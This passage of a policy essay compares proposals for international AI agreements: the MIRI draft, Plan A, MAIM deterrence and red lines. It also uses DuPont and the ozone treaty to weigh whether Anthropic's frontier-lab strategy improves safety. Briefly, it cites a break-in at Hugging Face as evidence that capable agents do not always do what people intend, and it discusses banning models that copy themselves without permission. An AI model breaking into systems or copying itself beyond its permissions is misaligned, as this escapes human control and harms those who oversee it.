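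Burnham thinks Britain can be an "honest broker" because it has good relations with the EU, the United States and China. But *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump has called warnings of an existential threat from AI a "HOAX". The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken the text of an agreement. Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of a domestic law, despite pressure from Parliament (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). If the talks produce little, Britain will have lost a year in which it could have regulated Google DeepMind.

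The first principle would be very demanding if governments took it literally. No developer can show that its most capable agents always do what people intend, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a clear counterexample. A text that every G20 member can sign will probably allow developers to continue.

### Red lines

A red line bans a particular use or behaviour of AI, however useful it might be. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The closest the United States and China have come to agreeing on one is their Lima statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

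Governments can ban a use of AI much as they ban a weapon. In 1995 they agreed to a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons were widely used. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. A victim would notice an attack but might struggle to prove who was responsible. The victim would decide how to respond, as it does now.

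Bans on behaviour, such as a model copying itself without permission, would bind developers, but they are harder to apply than limits on compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer might discover a banned capability only after building the model. Such a ban can therefore keep a dangerous model off the market, but it can't prevent anyone from creating one unless developers have to stop well before their models reach that capability. The stricter proposals limit compute instead, since inspectors can measure it before training starts.

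Red lines have wide support among scientists, including some in China. The American government objects more to an international body that would enforce them than to particular lines. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

### An agency like the IAEA, or a laboratory like CERN

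In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the IAEA. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers used a model. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke favourably of the idea that year.

The IAEA has shown that inspection can work on a large scale. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. It also inspects Taiwan, which isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an arrangement that includes the United States. An AI agency would need a similar arrangement, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

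The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checks whether nuclear material has gone missing. An AI agency would have to judge whether a model was safe, and scientists haven't agreed on a test for that. The agency could start by checking compute and collecting incident reports. If it found a serious breach, it would presumably turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty.

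CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states share machines that few of them could afford alone. A "CERN for AI" could be a public laboratory for safety research, which would cost governments money but wouldn't restrict any company. Researchers proposed a much more ambitious version in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only place allowed to build the most advanced AI. Governments would have to stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and everyone else from competing with it.

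A monopoly would end the race, but it would also put enormous power in one institution. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that controls frontier compute. Its decision-making would at first be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in the 1950s. Those six countries all relied on the United States for protection, whereas an AI organisation would have to include both the United States and its main rival.

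### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for slowing AI development. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but doesn't expect governments to follow it.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which two countries jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. The deal bans rapid self-improvement and requires companies to make all their AI research public, so governments can see what every lab is doing. The published research also lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so no small group of executives or officials controls the only superintelligence.

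Published algorithms spread easily, so the countries in the deal try to make most progress come from more compute, which inspectors can count. They also limit how fast compute can grow. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a cap that lets annual production of chips and robots quadruple each year. By 2032 the United States may have the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips and 80 million robots. The reviewer expects these caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious fair division.

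This is a slowdown only compared with what the group otherwise expects. In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Such a large stock of chips makes cheating easier. If inspectors missed one chip in a thousand in 2032, the United States could hide 5 million, about 170 times as many as a developer needs for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

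Plan A relies on threats to deter a breach. Each side places its data centres so that the other could destroy them, but the side that did so would lose its own. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains this standoff and the monitoring at length but has no real decision procedures. If American officials thought a Chinese model was too dangerous to train further and Chinese officials disagreed, the plan wouldn't settle who was right. They could argue, or one side could threaten to destroy both countries' computers.

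In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, readers on the forum LessWrong raised a different problem. One argued that open research would help someone find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, where no inspector would look, and he wanted governments to restrict the spread of new ideas. Another replied that if only the US and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it secretly. If the algorithm exists, neither openness nor secrecy would prevent someone from running it undetected, so Plan A works only if researchers don't find it for a long time.

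Semafor reports that some supporters of AI development reject the whole plan as "doomer" thinking. A day after the plan was published, Larsen (2026), one of the group's researchers, wrote in *Plan A* that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and listed questions for others to work on. The group also takes seriously a stricter alternative that it calls Plan S, which closely resembles the next proposal.

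### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. It sets limits by training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
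| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The largest training runs have already passed 10^26 operations, a hundred times the proposed limit for new models. People could keep using existing models, including open-weight ones that nobody can withdraw.

Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely for permitted work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the threshold for approval, but two years to perform 10^24, the threshold for a ban. A small group with unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the approval threshold, but a banned run would be very slow.

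Compute limits would soon fail without limits on research, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a permitted training run of 10^24 FLOP would, in a little over four years, match what a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves today. The draft agreement therefore bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview former AI researchers and keep track of their jobs. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, but millions of people have basic AI skills and might pursue a new idea on their own.

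Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even when a private citizen produces it. But AI research is already spread across universities and companies, and it underlies many harmless products. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the danger from AI justifies an exception.

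#### Who would enforce it

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could order "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council could also call for sanctions or make a violator give up its chips.

However, the council needs consensus to act, so China could block a challenge inspection in China, and the United States could do the same at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft would still give both countries continuous access to declared data centres, but it is weak against secret ones, which are the most likely source of suspicion between the two governments.

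If sanctions fail, the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or company that is trying to build superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The council reviews each action afterwards. The draft also allows these actions against countries outside the agreement. A country that leaves must first give up its large clusters.

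The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is already dated. They judged that existing models couldn't do much to advance AI research, and warned that an agreement would need more invasive controls once models could. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing part of the company's research unaided. The draft would ban the use of those models to build better ones, but it is unclear how reliably inspectors could tell that work from ordinary use.

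Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Their signatures show support for that aim, but not for chip seizures or research bans. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist, and they propose building up to the agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations and information exchanges.

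### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang that states could restrain one another without a treaty. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Countries would expect this, so none would try. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

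Rivals could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments keep the standoff stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

The main advantage of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it doesn't require a signed agreement. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage could lead to war. If companies made their projects very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable.

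It is also hard to know when to act. A nuclear launch is visible within minutes, whereas a lab might make the decisive advance through a series of ordinary software improvements. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but one that strikes without it may bomb a data centre that was only serving customers. Even a successful strike destroys chips but leaves any copies of the weights and the researchers' knowledge intact.

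Treaties and deterrence overlap, because both slowdown designs also rely on threats of force. The designs add inspection, which gives governments better evidence before they carry out a threat, and a way for an innocent country to prove its innocence.

### The argument for a halt, premise by premise

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes the case for seeking an agreement with China now. Lifland is one of the people behind Plan A. With the question of verification added, the argument runs as follows:

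1. Researchers need many more years to learn how to make superintelligence safe.
2. The American lead over China is much shorter than that.
3. The United States therefore needs an agreement with China to get enough time.
4. The two countries can verify such an agreement.

#### How long safety will take

Lifland doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, or make it reliably pursue the aims people give it. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still can't stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules, which should be much easier.

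Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Many people at the labs also expect AI to do much of the safety research. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sees some value in studying systems on the brink of superintelligence, because researchers can learn things from them that they can't learn from weaker models. A long halt at today's level would prevent researchers from getting that evidence. Scher and colleagues respond that models good enough to solve the safety problem may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

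Nobody has good evidence for how many years safety will take. On balance this strengthens the case for a halt, because a government can want the option of waiting ten years without being sure that safety will take that long. But it also means that a halt could have no natural end. Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed halt once safety researchers had a record of success lasting years, and the parties could argue indefinitely about whether researchers had achieved this.

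#### How long the lead is

This is the best supported premise. Chinese models trail American ones by three months to most of a year. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would give about six months before someone else caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would give perhaps a couple of years.

People who favour export controls reply that the United States can lengthen its lead, perhaps by months or conceivably by a year or two. That might be enough time to solve the safety problem without an agreement with China if the work takes eighteen months, but not if it takes ten years. The disagreement about China is therefore largely about how hard the safety problem is.

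#### Whether to seek an agreement

If making AI safe takes longer than any lead the United States could hold over China, the United States needs China's cooperation to wait safely, but China may not cooperate. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would then build powerful AI first. The American government doesn't want limits on its own companies, and China has asked to take part in making rules but hasn't offered to halt development.

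Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. Being willing to resume limits the harm if the pause fails to persuade China, but a pause of several months could use up the entire American lead before China's intentions were clear.

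Alexander also wants a global pause, but argues against companies stopping alone without a plan for what happens if the race continues. He would have careful companies keep their lead until the last moment, then use it to do safety research. If a global pause is unlikely, that is probably better than stopping alone. The risk is that every company will think the last moment is still some way off.

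#### Whether inspectors could check it

Inspectors could plausibly check large, declared sites within a few years, or sooner if they had constant physical access. But self-improving AI might arrive before the inspection equipment is ready, and as algorithms improve, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites. This favours an early agreement over a perfect one, since some of the chips that inspectors miss in 2027 will matter more in 2030.

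#### Whether a halt is worth its costs

The four premises leave out the benefits that a halt would delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a ten-year halt cut the risk of human extinction from 10% to 5%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 400 million lives on average. The halt would lead to as many deaths if AI could otherwise have prevented 40 million a year during that decade, or about two-thirds of all deaths. Even very optimistic forecasts for medicine rarely include such a large reduction so soon.

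But if the halt cut the risk by only one percentage point, it would do more harm than good if AI could prevent more than 8 million deaths a year, about one in eight, which is much more plausible. Counting future generations would heavily favour the halt, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. The chance that the halt fails and leaves a reckless state in the lead is a reason to continue.

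Critics also fear that a halt would concentrate power. Under the MIRI draft, two governments, one of them a dictatorship, would control who may train a model and would monitor researchers' careers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but reply that if the race continues, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence with very little public oversight. Plan A handles this objection better because it spreads the technology among dozens of companies. Its drawback is that AI would become much more powerful while the safety problem is still unsolved.

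### Two hard cases

An agreement is most likely to break when a member believes it is winning, or when a country capable of building frontier AI refuses to join. The proposals cope with these cases very differently:

| Proposal | A member that believes it is ahead | A capable state that stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Can carry on | Loses nothing |
| Red lines | Can stop just short of the line or deny crossing it | Risks retaliation if it crosses the line |
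| Agency like the IAEA | Faces inspection, but can block UN penalties if it has a veto | May lose access to technology |
| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | Must give up its lead | Becomes a rival laboratory |
| Plan A | Must publish its research and let others catch up | Can use the published research if it gets enough chips |
| MIRI draft | Keeps its existing models but can't build better ones | Faces chip controls, sanctions and possibly attack |
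| MAIM | Faces sabotage if rivals notice in time | Faces the same threat as everyone else |

Under Plan A, the leading country gives up more than it first appears to. In the two-country game described earlier, arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of arriving first if both race. Racing is then worth 7.6 to it, minus the damage from a more dangerous technology. A deal that lets its rival catch up gives each country an even chance, worth 6, so the leader should sign only if it expects the damage to exceed 1.6. For the country behind, racing is worth 4.4 minus the damage, so it gains from the deal even if it expects no damage. In practice, this would give Washington a reason to doubt Beijing's sincerity if Beijing agreed.

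The MIRI draft lets the leader keep its existing advantage, which might make signing easier. The agreement then has to prevent a country from suddenly breaking out of it. A country with 100,000 chips at one site could complete a frontier run in about a month. Inspectors on the site would probably notice at once, and the draft gives the accused government five days to explain itself, which leaves time to respond. But if that government were the United States or China, it could veto any finding against itself, and the other would have to choose between accepting the breach and attacking a nuclear power.

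Countries outside the agreement pose a similar problem. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. An AI coalition could constrain outsiders more at first, because it would control nearly all production of advanced chips. But smugglers have already brought enough chips into China for many frontier training runs, despite American export controls.

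If chip controls failed, the coalition would have to decide whether to use force. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The threat would be much less believable against Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons and many skilled engineers. If the United States and China led a halt, they would therefore need to offer such countries benefits, such as secure access to existing models and a seat on the council, before threatening them.

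## What influence means and the argument for seeking it by building AI

Only governments can impose a limit on every frontier developer, so a company that wants such a limit has to influence governments. Anthropic's founders believed that building frontier models themselves would let them reduce AI's dangers, partly by shaping the rules. Working out how much credit a company deserves for a new rule would help test that belief.

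### Influence, access, agreement and capture

Influence is a change in the rules that would not have happened without a particular actor. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) likewise treats it as a causal link between what an actor wants and what governments decide.

Access means only that officials hear the company, and meeting records and invitations to testify are enough to show it. Logeart (2025) found that organisations with access to EU policymakers were more likely to get their way, especially if they had many meetings or met senior officials. Political connections explained most of this effect, and the information lobbyists supplied explained much less. This is a problem for a lab that expects to influence policy through its technical knowledge. Access may also be a sign of success rather than its cause, since officials like to meet people they already agree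 with.

Agreement means that the lab wanted a rule that would have passed anyway. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing without a lab's support and a 70% chance with it. The lab has real influence because its support adds ten percentage points. But if the bill passes, there is a six-in-seven chance that it would have passed without the lab. Evidence of influence therefore has to be more specific than the bill's passage, such as a clause that appears in the draft after the lab proposed it, or a legislator who changed sides and can explain why.

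Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the regulated industry, or one firm in it, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. To prove capture, a critic has to show that the industry's pressure changed the rule and that the public would have been better off with a different one. A company's profit from a rule is reason for suspicion but doesn't prove capture, because a good rule can also be profitable.

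Researchers measure influence in three main ways, and Dür finds faults in all of them. They can trace a decision step by step, but much lobbying happens in private. They can ask the people involved, but lobbyists exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Or they can compare the result with what each group wanted, but this misses the influence of a group that prevented a worse result. Companies can also have influence without lobbying, because officials worry about where companies will invest.

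### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

The American chemical company DuPont is a useful test because it helped produce a successful treaty on its own product, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's.

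In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, while lobbying for a delay of two or three years and warning that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers acted faster than the government. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, stopped using CFCs in its spray cans in 1975, and other companies followed. The federal government banned most such uses later in the decade.

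In 1980 DuPont helped organise a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist wider limits. Soon afterwards, scientific reports lowered predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following June, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tried. They recommended holding production at its current level, and management agreed. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported an international limit. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production. In March 1988 a scientific panel found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont pledged to phase out CFCs entirely.

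#### Science, substitutes or profit

DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said the company had acted as soon as hard evidence appeared. The timing of the 1988 pledge supports his account. Earlier that month, DuPont was still saying that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a statement quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study. The panel's report is the obvious explanation for such a quick reversal.

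Scientific evidence explains the 1986 decision less well, because researchers were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. The availability of substitutes doesn't explain the timing either. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained legal.

Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit and to the threat of American regulation. The main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules that its European competitors would escape, whereas an international limit would bind them too.

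This is the most convincing account of 1986, and Smith (1998) also concludes that DuPont put its shareholders first. That doesn't mean the scientists' advice was a pretext. The advice and the company's commercial interest both favoured a limit, so DuPont could sincerely act on both.

#### What difference DuPont made

DuPont probably had real influence. It used the Alliance to bring along the companies that used CFCs, and it pressed other producers to follow. The European producers distrusted its motives but reluctantly accepted a limit. Once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, governments had a much stronger case for a phase-out.

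Some of this influence weakened the rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a phase-out within about ten years. DuPont wanted twenty to thirty, and preferred the treaty's compromise to a stricter American law. Without DuPont, the United States might have acted faster and the rest of the world more slowly.

The Montreal Protocol made money for DuPont, but "regulatory capture" describes it poorly because the public got a thicker ozone layer. Congress also taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont planned to sell.

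### Which of DuPont's conditions hold for AI

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the treaty to a combination of politics, science and economic incentives. Their account suggests six conditions that let one firm matter:

| Condition | CFCs in 1986 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, fewer than half a dozen major ones | Mostly, but anyone can copy open weights |
| A leader whose choice affects the whole market | Yes | Partly; three American labs are close together, and Chinese ones are months behind |
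| A safer product to sell instead | Yes, within about five years | No |
| Higher profits under regulation | Yes, for the largest producers | Doubtful |
| A credible threat of stricter national rules | Yes | Some in the EU and American states, little from Washington |
| Alarming evidence that the public understands | The ozone hole | The summer's break-ins, which injured nobody |

The biggest difference is that DuPont had a substitute. It could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerants, but no lab can offer customers a model that does everything a frontier model does and that researchers know how to control. DuPont was also abandoning an old product with poor margins, whereas frontier models are Anthropic's main business. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

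A safety-focused lab could still gain from some rules. If a law required every developer to pay for outside testing, a lab that already did so would face little extra cost, and its rivals would face more. Maxwell and Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" for a coalition of campaigners and a company that stands to profit from the rules they seek. Such a coalition can produce good law, but the lab will prefer rules it already meets.

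### The argument for building AI in order to make it safer

A safety-focused lab is a frontier developer that gives reducing AI's dangers as a reason for its existence. The case for founding one has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will be built whether or not this company builds it.
2. Being at the frontier gives the company influence that it could not have from outside.
3. The company will use that influence for safety despite commercial pressure.
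4. The resulting gain exceeds the harm of speeding up the race.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that makes sense "if powerful AI is coming regardless". It adds that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence on policy and industry norms.

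Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that a company run this way could "reduce the overall risk from AI compared to what it would be" without that company. He expects some of the benefit to come from a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices, and some from advocating rules. This claim is counterfactual, like the definition of influence, so having a safer model than OpenAI's would not be enough to prove it.

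### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

Critics reply that the labs create the inevitability they use to justify building AI, because each new lab gives the others one more competitor to point to. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic.

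In an open letter to employees of frontier labs, Bengio (2026) rejects both the claim that America must beat China and each company's belief that it alone can be trusted to win. He urges employees who put safety first to leave. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" there.

For a single company, though, the first premise is hard to deny. If Anthropic had closed in December 2026, OpenAI and Google would have continued, and Moonshot was only months behind. The premise doesn't hold for all the companies together, because they could agree to stop. It therefore gives a company a reason to keep building while no agreement exists, but doesn't excuse it from seeking one. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back would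 currently risk prosecution under competition law. Governments would have to give them legal protection.

The premise also leaves open when powerful AI will arrive. Someone can think it is inevitable in the long run and still think a few companies' decisions will determine whether researchers get three years or fifteen to prepare. Amodei calls a pause infeasible but wants legal limits on the speed of development, so he doesn't treat the date as fixed either.

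### Whether influence requires a frontier lab

People who don't build AI also shape its rules. In the ozone case, university chemists found the danger, a floor polish maker led the market away from CFCs, and campaigners and regulators demanded the cuts, though none of them made CFCs. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and does not run a frontier lab. In autumn 2026 he briefed the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei, and by his account all three gave very similar speeches. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI. In 2025, governors and child-safety groups helped defeat the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

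Running a frontier lab still has advantages. Bengio concedes that employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. A lab can test a safeguard on the most capable models and show legislators what it costs, which makes it harder for a rival to claim that a rule is impossible to follow. Officials also have to consider a large company's investment plans, though they will do the same for a rival that opposes the rules.

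Much of the informational advantage exists because labs keep the information private. METR learned a great deal about Anthropic's research without building a model, but only because Anthropic gave METR's staff access and agreed to what they would publish after redactions. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, partly to show that independent checks are possible. If the law required such access, outsiders would have much of the information that now makes a frontier lab's testimony valuable. The second premise is therefore strongest today, while disclosure is mostly voluntary, and a lab that got good disclosure laws passed would weaken it.

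### OpenAI and the pull of commerce

OpenAI is the best available test of whether a lab keeps its purpose under commercial pressure. Its founders set it up as a non-profit and said its research should benefit humanity without having to make money for investors. In a 2018 charter, it promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

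Computing power cost more than donors could cover, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft put in $1 billion. The non-profit controlled the company, and its directors kept the legal power to overrule the investors.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many also stood to lose money, because the dismissal put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors never claimed that a specific safety dispute was the reason, and they explained themselves badly. But the episode showed that a board can have full legal control of a lab and still be unable to use it against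 the staff and the main investor.

OpenAI also changed what it asked of governments. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that required no licence, arguing that such rules should be federal. Earlier that year the two leaders of its team for controlling superintelligence resigned, and one, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

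In October 2025 OpenAI became a more conventional company, though a non-profit foundation still appoints its board under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change that agreement to make a stock-market listing easier.

This history is strong evidence against trusting a founding mission alone, but weaker evidence that commercial pressure always overrides one. OpenAI still publishes safety research, and its chief scientist has called for mandatory rules. Nobody knows what the field would look like if OpenAI had never existed.

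### How Anthropic tries to hold itself to its purpose

Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI change, and they built several protections into their company before it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

The first is its legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. But the duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance, so being harmed by a model isn't enough. In a listed company, those suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

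Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In October its four members were the head of a global health charity, a national security analyst, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it can act only by giving advice or choosing directors (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

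The seven co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so public shareholders can't outvote it (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders can't agree, the share follows the public shareholders' vote. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

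Together these devices protect Anthropic well against a hostile shareholder who wants faster profits, but less well against its own founders and staff. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, a trust that tried to remove Amodei over safety could face the same kind of opposition that defeated OpenAI's board, and these opponents would have the votes to overrule it. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their personal interest in the share price. But each held about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so the fifth they keep would still be worth about $4 billion.

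#### Pressure that doesn't need votes

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. That much cash could give the company some freedom to turn down business, but it has promised to spend far more. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, about six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for them, whatever its shareholders think.

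Some of Anthropic's suppliers have a say through their contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A lab that delayed a model for six months might miss such a target, and neither its trustees nor the holders of special shares could change the contract.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and part of its lead for its mission. Critics point to a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the bill as a case of business interests winning over safety. The third premise is more plausible for Anthropic than it was for OpenAI, because outside investors have fewer ways to take control, but it still depends on seven people resisting pressures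 that grow with the company.

### Whether another competitor does more harm than good

A new lab hires scarce researchers, buys chips and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues described earlier, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. Amodei admits that although a leading company can pull rivals more strongly towards better practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

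Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back from the public, partly because it didn't want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the AI rush began without Anthropic. This episode supports the argument that a careful lab does little to speed up a race that others are already running.

The reply has become weaker as Anthropic has grown. By December 2026 its models led the field, and METR estimated that they had been improving almost twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz also finds that the company's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and that the company told investors in a filing that it would lose to rivals without it. He reads the filing as a promise to slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

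This puts the second and fourth premises in conflict. To have much influence on the rules, a lab has to be large and near the front of the race, but a lab of that size can't also claim that its effect on the race's speed is negligible. Its defenders have to show that it changes the rules more than the speed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a 30% chance of securing a rule that cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. On average, this lowers the risk by 0.6 points. Suppose also that the lab brings powerful AI forward by six months, and that each extra year of preparation would have cut the risk by one point. Losing those six months raises the risk by 0.5 points, so the lab lowers it by 0.1 points overall. If the chance of securing the rule is 20%, the average benefit falls to 0.4 points and the lab raises the risk by 0.1 points overall.

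The lab's safety research would add to the gain, and any corners a rival cut in response would add to the harm. The comparison should also include what the lab's staff would have done elsewhere. A researcher who left for METR or a government institute might win a smaller change in the rules without speeding up AI development.

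## How one company's safety practices spread to rivals and into law

Amodei mainly answers the charge that Anthropic speeds up the race by saying that it also makes its rivals more careful, which he calls the "race to the top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

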